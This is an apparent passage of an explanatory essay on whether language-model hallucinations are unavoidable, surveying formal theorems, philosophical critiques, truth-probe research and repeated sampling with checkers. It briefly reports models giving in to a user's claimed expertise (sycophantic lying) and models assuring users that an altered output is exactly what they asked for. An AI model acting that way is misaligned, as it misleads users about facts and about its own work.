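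The proof uses a technique called diagonalization. Xu and colleagues list all the models under consideration as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If they define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s, and so on, every model is wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they instead define the correct answer to each question sᵢ as something that none of the models from h₀ to hᵢ gives.

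Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models. By the same method, a pocket calculator gets every sum wrong if the correct answer is defined as one more than the total. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. This is the weakest step in the paper, because the proof shows that for any given model some set of correct answers will contradict it, but not that the questions people actually ask have such answers.

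Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't depend on a contrived truth. One is the task of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, over a trillion when n is 40, so any system whose working time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ must fail once n is large enough. The same limit applies to people and ordinary software, and a system can avoid a false answer by replying that the list is too long. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their main theorem doesn't cover models that get further information from databases or other tools, and that it offers little insight into probabilities.

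Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, then all the questions after the 30th together come up about once in a billion requests. A model could get all of these infinitely many questions wrong, and hardly any user would notice.

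Their own theorem is that some training method can push the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question, given enough error-free training data. The proof uses a program that memorizes every question and answer in the data and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, almost every question people ask will already be in it.

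Nobody could build a chatbot this way, because Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ training examples for questions of up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet. They acknowledge that the amount can be huge and present the program only as a device for the proof. The program still shows that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people see in practice, since that argument would hold equally well for a system that almost never made errors.

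The memorizing program also shows how their result fits with the birthday bound. In a world with fixed facts and fixed questions, the share of questions missing from the data and the singleton rate both shrink toward zero as the data grows. This may not hold for real collections of text. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears only once even as the collection grows.

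### Learning from correct examples alone

A third group of theorems concerns whether a program can learn to produce valid sentences from valid examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game between an adversary and a program. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about some subject. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, until every string has eventually appeared. After each string, the program must try to produce a new one from the same language, and it is never told whether it was right. The program succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

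Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had studied a version in which the program has to name the language, and found this impossible for most interesting lists of candidate languages. A simplified version of an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows why. Let the strings be whole numbers, and let the candidates be "all whole numbers" and, for every whole number a, "all whole numbers from a upward". If the lowest number so far is −3, the language might stop there or continue downward forever. If the language has a lowest number, a program that answers "all whole numbers" is wrong, and no later number will reveal the error. If it doesn't, a program that always names the lowest number so far as the floor will have to keep changing its answer.

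However, the program can easily produce a valid new number by adding one to the highest number it has seen, which is correct for every candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some program succeeds at this task for every countable list of languages, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the method. The program keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and picks a new string from a language far down the chain. Eventually the chain includes the true language, and every language below it contains only valid strings.

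This shows that a program that learns only from examples need not keep making mistakes forever. But for infinite lists there is no general limit on how long the mistakes continue, and the program cannot determine when it has made its last one, so a user would not know when to stop checking.

### Validity against breadth

The program that always adds one to the highest number never makes a mistake, but it never produces a negative number either, even if the language contains all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw the same tendency in their general method. Early on, its output is too broad and includes mistakes, and later it covers an ever narrower part of the language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes the question they left open, whether a program must give up breadth to be valid.

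Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, used a strict definition of breadth. As the training sample grows, the set of strings a model could produce must come to match the valid strings it hasn't yet seen, with nothing missing and nothing false. They proved that if a given list of candidate languages makes it impossible to identify the right one from examples, no model that writes token by token can meet this requirement for every language on the list. A model that did could be used to identify the language, by testing which strings it might produce and comparing the results with the candidates, and Gold and Angluin had already shown that such identification is impossible.

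The proof needs a way to decide whether the model can produce a given string, which token-by-token generation always provides. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a list of languages for which no program can combine breadth with validity.

The definition is very demanding because it requires that a model could produce every true sentence, which nobody needs from a chatbot. It also treats a false sentence that the model would write once in 10⁵⁰ attempts the same as one it writes every day. Kalai and Vempala point out that any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally hallucinate, and that what matters is how often.

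The result also depends on the model seeing only valid examples. If it also sees invalid strings labeled as invalid, breadth without error becomes possible for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of post-training, in which people or automatic checkers mark some outputs as bad. Their theorem is thus another limit on pretraining rather than on finished systems.

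A looser definition of breadth makes the conflict much milder. In the whole-number example, the program can guess the next number down whenever the lowest number revealed so far changes. If the language has a lowest number, this happens only finitely often, so the program makes only finitely many mistakes. If it has no lowest number, every guess is correct and the guesses keep going lower. Risking some mistakes lets the program produce negative numbers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei have shown that for every countable list of languages, some program can eventually produce half of the target language, measured by density, with finitely many mistakes. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

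Panigrahi and colleagues then considered programs that may keep making mistakes forever, but at a limited rate. They proved that for every rate above zero, up to and including 100 percent, there is a collection of languages that a program can handle at that rate but no lower. They also found a collection for which the adversary can prevent any program from ever producing a correct string.

These results concern uncountable collections of languages, which are too large for any numbered list, so they do not prove a minimum hallucination rate for language models. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, since one can list all the programs. For countable collections, a program need make only finitely many mistakes. Even a rate of zero allows infinitely many errors if they become rare enough. A program that erred only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would never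 stop making mistakes, but it would make only 20 in its first million steps.

### Who the theorems apply to

| Result | Applies to | What makes errors unavoidable | Information about frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds from judging and from facts seen once | Pretrained models that closely match their training text | Having to state facts the text doesn't settle | A minimum rate |
| Reward for guessing | Anyone taking the test, people included | Nothing, since abstaining is allowed | None |
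| Diagonal argument | Any computer program | A truth defined to contradict the program | None |
| Breadth against validity | Any token-by-token writer that learns from valid examples only | Having to cover every valid string | None |
| Hierarchy of hallucination rates | Any learner in the game, people included | An uncountable collection of possible languages | A minimum rate, but only for special collections |

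Only the bounds in the first row give a minimum error rate for something that resembles a real language model, and they stop applying once post-training breaks the model's match with the training text. Part of the reasoning behind them also applies to people. Anyone who has to guess a stranger's birthday will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A person can usually refuse to guess, but a pretrained model that imitates confident text will name a date.

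Falsehoods are therefore unavoidable for a pretrained model on arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts. None of the theorems proves that they are unavoidable for a finished system that may abstain or look things up, or that such a system will be accurate.

The other half of the third premise is that nothing in the process tracks truth, and here the 2025 bound points the other way. Rearranged, it becomes

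err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ)/2

Suppose a pretrained model states false birthdays 5 percent of the time and δ is 1 percent. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, it can misclassify at most about 3.1 percent of the test statements. A model that closely matches its training text and rarely errs must therefore give most true statements a higher probability than most false ones. The test uses randomly chosen errors, so the model could still assign high probability to popular misconceptions, which are few but common in what people write.

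## Whether anything in a model keeps track of what is true

Despite the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved, many critics deny that a language model has any connection to truth. They often say that models lack "grounding", a word with at least four meanings.

Grounding can mean reference, a link between words and the things they are about. It can mean that an answer depends on a particular source, so that changing the source would change the answer. It can also mean sensitivity to truth, where something in the process responds differently to a true statement than to a false one that sounds equally plausible. Some writers also use the word to mean answerability, a speaker's obligation to justify a statement or take it back.

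Depending on a source, responding to the facts and being answerable for errors do not always occur together. A photocopy depends on its original, even if the original is full of mistakes. A thermometer responds to the temperature, but nobody can hold it to account for a bad reading. A company's spokesperson is answerable for figures they cannot check.

The third premise of the typing-monkey argument is that nothing in the process is sensitive to truth. Much of the best-known criticism is about reference or answerability, and can be right about those without supporting this premise.

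### Reference and the octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her colleague Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about how words refer to things. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

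The argument's premises are that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, and that a system trained only on words never observes that relation. If both are true, training on more text won't teach the system what words mean.

Bender and Koller also predicted that such systems could not do certain things, and some of these predictions have failed. A comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the later debate, cites their claim that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models have done this for years. People who write about sums mostly add correctly, so the text contains information about arithmetic as well as wording.

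In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no picture or description of the board. A second program could still read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model. When the researchers altered those numbers, the model's predictions changed to match the new position. Othello is an unusually favorable case because the moves fully determine the position, while text doesn't fully determine most facts about the world, such as how a bear behaves.

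*Polly Wants a Better Argument* replies to Bender and Koller that models trained by reinforcement learning meet Bender and Koller's own standard for "partial grounding". If training favors Java programs that pass their tests, the model learns from what the programs do as well as from their text. The essay concludes that modern models seem to have access to the meaning of Java. It adds that Bender and Koller's argument either covers only systems trained to predict strings, in which case it no longer applies to the leading models, or covers the leading models too, in which case its premises are false of them.

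For code and mathematics, then, training can connect a model's output to something outside the text. Whether the word "bear" in a model's output refers to bears depends on one's theory of meaning, and no benchmark will settle it. But the answer may matter less than the story suggests. An octopus that had never seen a stick could probably still give the islander good advice if it had read a library of survival manuals.

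### How far the parrot extends

Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* identifies at least seven claims in later uses of the phrase. Some people mean that models only store how often one word follows another, which, according to the essay, has been refuted. Others mean that a model can't take part in the social practice of giving reasons, which no experiment could refute.

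Mitchell has since narrowed the phrase in a March 2026 post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she distinguishes language models from the AI systems built on them and doesn't count the systems as parrots. On that reading, people who apply the phrase to a chatbot with web search and a calculator go further than Mitchell, who helped coin it. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating fluent software as human. The essay accepts this danger but doubts that the 2021 paper used the phrase for that purpose.

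Another critic makes a similar retreat in *On Flocks*, which proposes replacing "stochastic parrot" with "stochastic flocks" for systems made up of several agents. The paper cites a diagram of how the agents in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code work together.

Bender's own claims are stronger. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a fortune-telling toy with 20 stock answers. Taken literally, her claim is wrong. GPT-5 correctly answered 55 percent of SimpleQA's questions without searching the web, and random guesses at names, dates and numbers would almost never be right. If she meant that pretraining doesn't reward truth as such, she was correct, but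 a process that doesn't target truth can still produce accurate output.

### Indifference to truth

"ChatGPT is Bullshit", a 2024 paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, makes the most direct case that language models are indifferent to truth. It uses "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, for statements made without regard to whether they are true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it.

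They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. Hicks and colleagues call its output "soft" bullshit, a label that requires no intention to mislead. They argue more tentatively that the output is also "hard" bullshit, which does require that intention, on the grounds that ChatGPT's function is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner.

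*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent, and that the danger is software that simulates expertise without a logical basis. But even someone who accepts the charge of soft bullshit learns little from it about how often a model errs. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance. A thermometer is also indifferent to truth in their sense, but people rely on it because its mercury responds to heat. The argument also needs the claim that nothing inside the model responds to truth, which doesn't follow from the model's lack of intentions.

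Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take a different skeptical view. In a 2025 *Science* article, they argue that large models are a new cultural and social technology rather than intelligent agents. Like writing or print, the models let people use information that others have accumulated. Shalizi, a statistician, puts this more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), on his blog Three-Toed Sloth. He describes a model as a probability distribution fitted to an enormous collection of text, and a prompt as a way of choosing which part of the distribution to sample. The model treats contexts that look different as similar, so it can give sensible answers to prompts that never occurred in its training data, but this smoothing also loses information.

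On this account, a model can produce a falsehood because people wrote it or because the smoothing blurred an important distinction, such as between two scientists with the same surname. Shalizi denies that models have beliefs or goals, or that they reason. But a library's card catalog has no beliefs either, and a good one is very reliable. So although his view is as dismissive of machine minds as Bender's, it doesn't imply any particular error rate.

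Shalizi also calls language models high-order Markov chains, while *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says they are not Markov chains. The disagreement is mostly about words. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. A model with a fixed limit on how much text it can take in at once fits this definition if the "state" is all the text within that limit. Calling the model a Markov chain doesn't make its calculation simple, and Shalizi is astonished that a Markov chain can do so much.

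What developers train a model to do, which the skeptics emphasize, doesn't settle what the model has learned. Natural selection favored animals that reproduced, but some of those animals can also do algebra. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a tiny model trained on addition that wraps around at 113, the way hours wrap around at 12. The model first memorized its training examples. With further training, it developed a general method based on trigonometry that also worked on sums outside its training data. So fitting examples can produce a real procedure, at least in a tiny model with one narrow task.

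There is also some reason to expect pretraining to make models sensitive to truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models learn to group writers into truthful and untruthful kinds. The same sentence continues differently in an encyclopedia than on a conspiracy website, so a model predicts better if it infers which kind of author wrote the text. Grouping writers this way would give a model information about truth, but it would also let the model continue in an untruthful style whenever the context suggested one.

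### Reading truth from a model's activations

Researchers can look for such information directly. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. Researchers feed the model statements they have labeled true or false, record its activations h at the end of each statement, and fit a list of weights w so that

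p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

is close to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. This is a linear probe, and w is called a truth direction. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, perfect separation scores 1, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi tested every layer of four small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from the fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B onward. But between the fourth and tenth layers, it got negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, so it must have been responding to something other than truth. In the middle layers, a probe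 trained only on plain sentences also worked well on negated ones.

The signal appeared later and was less stable from layer to layer when the task required working something out, as with equations such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 and statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when a model has to compute and store intermediate results. The models could not write out their working first, so the result may not apply to models that do.

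Such a probe may have learned to detect what people usually write rather than what is true. People rarely get the location of Paris wrong, so either kind of probe would do well on these sentences. The negated sentences are a better test, since hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Australia. Popular misconceptions would be better still, because people often repeat them even though they are false.

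In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical behavior. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

The same probes did little better than guessing, at about 0.55, when the model was giving in to a user. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a different answer from the model's. They counted cases where the model switched to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. The post-training that turned the model into a chatbot made this kind of falsehood harder to detect with a general probe. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes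 for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on such cases before post-training, and a comparable probe scored 0.62 afterward.

In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked factual truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked obedience would have scored close to 1. The ordinary probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither very well.

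A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the information was present even where narrower probes missed it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the related point that a probe fitted only to cases where the model complies with a prescribed answer can't separate truth from what the instructions called for. Such a probe may fail on other cases even though a different linear probe could still recover the truth.

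Information in a model's activations may also have no effect on what the model writes. Ying and colleagues tested this by pushing the activations along the directions they had found. Pushing along a direction specific to one kind of statement raised the model's confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones. Pushing along the general truth direction made performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though an observer can read it.

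Probes need labeled examples and access to the model's activations, and they don't always work on material that differs from their training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested them on medical questions. Changing the register of the language left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and switching to a different collection of texts both caused failures. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Obeso and colleagues that probes trained on long answers transfer to short ones, but not the reverse. This makes it harder to use the one-sentence datasets to build a lie detector for essays.

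### Signals of not knowing

A model could also avoid falsehoods by responding to gaps in its own knowledge, even if it doesn't represent truth in general. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. The estimates were good on the kinds of questions used in training. On new kinds, they were still informative but less well calibrated. The estimated probabilities rose, as they should, when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. The models are now very old, and the result is mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that a model's activations contain some information about what it can answer.

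In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and used a language model to group those with the same meaning. They then computed the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose ten answers to the question of when a bridge opened all give 1931 in different words. Their "semantic entropy" is zero because they all mean the same thing. If four answers give 1931, three give 1928, two give 1935 and one gives 1940, the semantic entropy is 1.85 bits, a sign that the model is guessing. Ordinary entropy would be high in both cases if the wording varied enough.

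Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. At 0.79, the method ranks a right answer and a wrong one in the wrong order about one time in five. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero, even if the answer is wrong.

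Later work found a mechanism behind some refusals. Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models and found patterns of activation, called features, that distinguish familiar names of athletes, films, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened a feature for unfamiliar names, the chat model declined to answer questions about famous people. Strengthening one for familiar names made it invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. These features clearly influence what the model writes, unlike the general truth direction.

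Anthropic reported something similar in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks about a person, features associated with declining to answer are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model will therefore name Michael Jordan's sport but decline to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. The mechanism fails when a familiar name suppresses these features but the model can't supply the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write.

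This evidence bears on a common complaint from programmers and other regular users in 2026 that models complete tasks when they should decline. A user who asks for a small change to a picture may get a different picture, with an assurance that it is exactly what they wanted. The complaint has a basis in how models work, because a model always produces some text, and it produces "I can't do this" only if training has made that response probable. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, training made declining the default for questions about people. But an agent halfway through a long task may have no cue as simple as an unfamiliar name that it is about to fail.

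Newer models can selectively decline questions they are likely to get wrong. On Artificial Analysis' test, the answers that Gemini 4 Carbon gave were right far more often than if it had declined questions at random. Something in the model, whatever the mechanism, distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

So the claim that nothing in the process tracks truth is false, but the signals that do are partial. They work best on recalled facts and on questions where a model's guesses vary, and worst when a model is consistently wrong or goes along with a user's mistake. Users are also unlikely to notice those errors.

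### Answers that depend on a source

Retrieval is the usual way to ground an answer in a source. A search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. This supplies facts that were too recent or too rare for the model to learn in training. A chatbot that links to its sources also lets the user check the answer, which partly addresses Bender's complaint in her lecture that a search engine directs people to sources, while a model's words come from nowhere they can identify.

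She was not impressed by retrieval either. The Student Life quotes her as saying that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". Hicks and colleagues similarly argued that a model uses a database only to make its text more convincing. The comparison to paper mache is partly fair, because the model rewrites what it retrieves and can introduce errors. But researchers can test how much an answer depends on its source. If a retrieved report gives a town's population as 4,100, a researcher can change the figure to 4,900 and ask again. If the answer changes to 4,900, it depended on the report. If it stays at 4,100, the figure probably came from the model's training, even if the answer links to the report.

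The same test shows why an answer can depend on a source without being true. If a model repeats the altered figure, its answer is well grounded in the source but wrong about the town.

A cited answer can also misreport a good source. Suppose a study finds that a drug shortened hospital stays for patients under 65. A model might cite it for the claim that the drug shortens hospital stays, leaving out the age limit. It might also cite the study for a reduction in deaths, which the study never measured. Or it might attach the link to a claim it would have made anyway, or link to a page that doesn't mention the drug, much as Gemini did when asked about Elon Musk in the broadcasters' audit.

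Tools connect some of a model's words to particular things outside its training text, though only to things the tools can reach. When a model runs a program to add up a column of figures, the total comes from the computer's arithmetic, not from a prediction about what text usually comes next. The model can still choose the wrong column or miscopy the result. An agent that opens a file gets the file's actual contents, and if it changes the file and runs it, it also gets the result. The octopus had no such contact with the islands. But a program that returns stale data will mislead an agent as easily as a bad web page.

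### Who answers for a statement

The 2021 parrot paper also warned that people tend to read fluent text as if it expressed the intentions of someone with "accountability for what is said", although a language model's text has nobody like that behind it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* regards this as the most philosophically sophisticated version of the parrot argument and calls it "caged, rather than killed". The argument concerns a model's social position, so no improvement in the model could refute it, but it also can't establish that a model reasons badly or gets its facts wrong.

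The cultural-technology view leads to a similar conclusion. In an example Three-Toed Sloth repeats from the *Science* article, someone uses a bot to write a job application. The bot connects the applicant with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier letters. None of them vouches for the new letter, and most will never know they contributed to it. If the letter claims a qualification the applicant doesn't have, the applicant will have to explain the false claim.

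A model can print an apology or a correction, but it can't pay damages or lose a license. In the court cases with invented citations, judges held the lawyers who signed the filings responsible. Someone can take responsibility for a model's output without knowing how the model works, just as a newspaper takes responsibility for a freelancer's article. Before doing so, they will want a good reason to believe the output, such as having checked it or knowing how often similar output has been right. Accountability is separate from accuracy, since a lawyer can be answerable for a filing and still be wrong, and a model would not be answerable even if it never made a mistake.

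## Generating many answers and selecting with an outside checker

A person can vouch for the answers they select from a model even if most of its answers are wrong, as long as they have a good way to find the right ones. They can ask for a hundred answers, run each through a checker, and keep those that pass. Of the practical uses of language models, this is the closest to monkeys typing while an outside reader picks out the good text. How well the method works depends on how often the model produces a right answer and how accurate the checker is.

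### Coverage and selection precision

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a finished output, such as a proof program, a set of software tests or a person. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 63 percent after 100 attempts and over 99 percent after 500. Coverage is the average of this chance over a set of problems.

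Selection precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Borges's library has perfect coverage, but its visitors have no checker.

### The experiment named after the monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts improve a model's results in *Large Language Monkeys*. Their summary, *Monkey Business*, describes language models as "smart monkeys at keyboards". They tested models on two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and MATH), programming contest problems, theorems to prove in the formal language Lean, and real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects (SWE-bench Lite). For most of these sets, they generated 10,000 independent attempts per problem.

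To estimate coverage at a smaller number of attempts k, they counted how many of a problem's N attempts were right, C, and computed

1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the N would all be wrong.

On SWE-bench Lite, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. Making several attempts with the DeepSeek model could also cost less than making one with another model. Five attempts per issue from DeepSeek solved about 30 percent for $11 in total, while one attempt per issue from GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

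The 56 percent figure is coverage, based on which attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. Developers wrote some of those tests alongside the actual fix, so a programmer with a new bug report wouldn't have them.

The word problems had no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried picking the most common answer, picking the one that a separately trained scoring model (a reward model) rated highest, and combining the two. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

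Voting misses right answers that turn up only once in a thousand attempts. The researchers read 105 worked solutions to GSM8K problems that had ended in the right answer, and the reasoning was correct in over 90 percent of them. This suggests that the rare right answers weren't just lucky guesses, and that a better checker could have detected their correct reasoning.

The models are very old, but this is still some of the best experimental evidence for the critics' point about selection. The model had written a correct answer to nearly every MATH problem, but the usual methods picked it out less than half the time.

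### Why coverage follows a power law

If every SWE-bench Lite issue had been equally hard, a 15.9 percent success rate would have given 99 percent coverage after about 27 attempts. Coverage rose much more slowly than that. Brown and colleagues found that in many cases it roughly followed

coverage ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems is then close to a power of k. This is odd at first sight, because the chance of failing one particular problem k times is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially.

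Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, credits the explanation to Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who traced the power law to a long tail of problems with very low success rates. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the ones left over are harder and harder. For example, suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that a problem is still unsolved after k attempts is

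∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

so reducing the unsolved share tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. For a single problem with a 50 percent success rate, ten more attempts would reduce the chance of failure a thousandfold. More generally, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p to the power α − 1, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k to the power −α. A small α means that many problems are nearly hopeless.

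Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, had an average success rate of 27 percent on MATH. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar calculates only 61 percent from the actual success rates, because the model almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Let t be the share of right answers that a checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The selection precision on a problem is

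pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 percent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of these but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. With 100,000 attempts, it accepts about ten times as many of each, so the proportion stays the same. If the checker instead accepts only 0.01 percent of wrong answers, about 99 percent of the answers it accepts are right.

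Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random and fails if there are none. If s is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt, which is the denominator above, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(pt/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

This is how it works out when 1 percent of attempts are right and the checker accepts every right answer:

| Attempts | No wrong answers accepted | 0.01% of wrong answers accepted | 1% of wrong answers accepted |
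|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

A poor checker makes little difference over ten attempts because there are few wrong answers for it to accept. Over thousands of attempts it can accept many more, so its precision limits how reliable the selected answers are.

Rejecting right answers is a less serious fault than accepting wrong ones. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones, the user needs about twice as many attempts but can still trust any answer that passes.

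The formula is easier to apply as odds. Among accepted answers, the odds of being right are

p/(1 − p) × t/f

so f has to be far smaller than p. On a problem that a model solves once in a million attempts, even a checker that accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000 has a selection precision of about 1 percent. The hardest problems, where people have most reason to make many attempts, therefore need the strictest checkers.

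Adding checks helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Running the same tests twice usually gives the same result. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models used as judges.

### Why no checker rescues random typing

For the monkeys, p is too small for generating and checking many answers to help. Uniform typing produces 200 characters of typical English, true or false, with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴³. Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees could type about 3 × 10¹¹⁰ passages of that length before the end of the universe. The chance that even one of them is readable is about 3 × 10⁻¹³³, so a perfect checker would almost certainly reject them all. A checker that wrongly accepted only one passage in 10¹⁰⁰, which is better than any existing checker, would still accept about 30 billion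 passages of gibberish.

On some tasks, language models can be like the monkeys, with right answers too rare for repeated attempts to find. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from the Pythia family on the programming contest problems, and none solved any in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02 percent of the problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. A checker is useful only if training has made right answers common enough to appear in a feasible number of attempts.

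### Weak tests and weak models

Programmers usually check code by running tests, which compare its behavior on chosen inputs with the expected behavior. A wrong program can pass if none of those inputs exposes the fault. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this matters, using two collections of short programming tasks with both original tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to determine which accepted programs were correct.

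Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the extended tests. For some models, the share of correct programs among those that passed was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they couldn't match it even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

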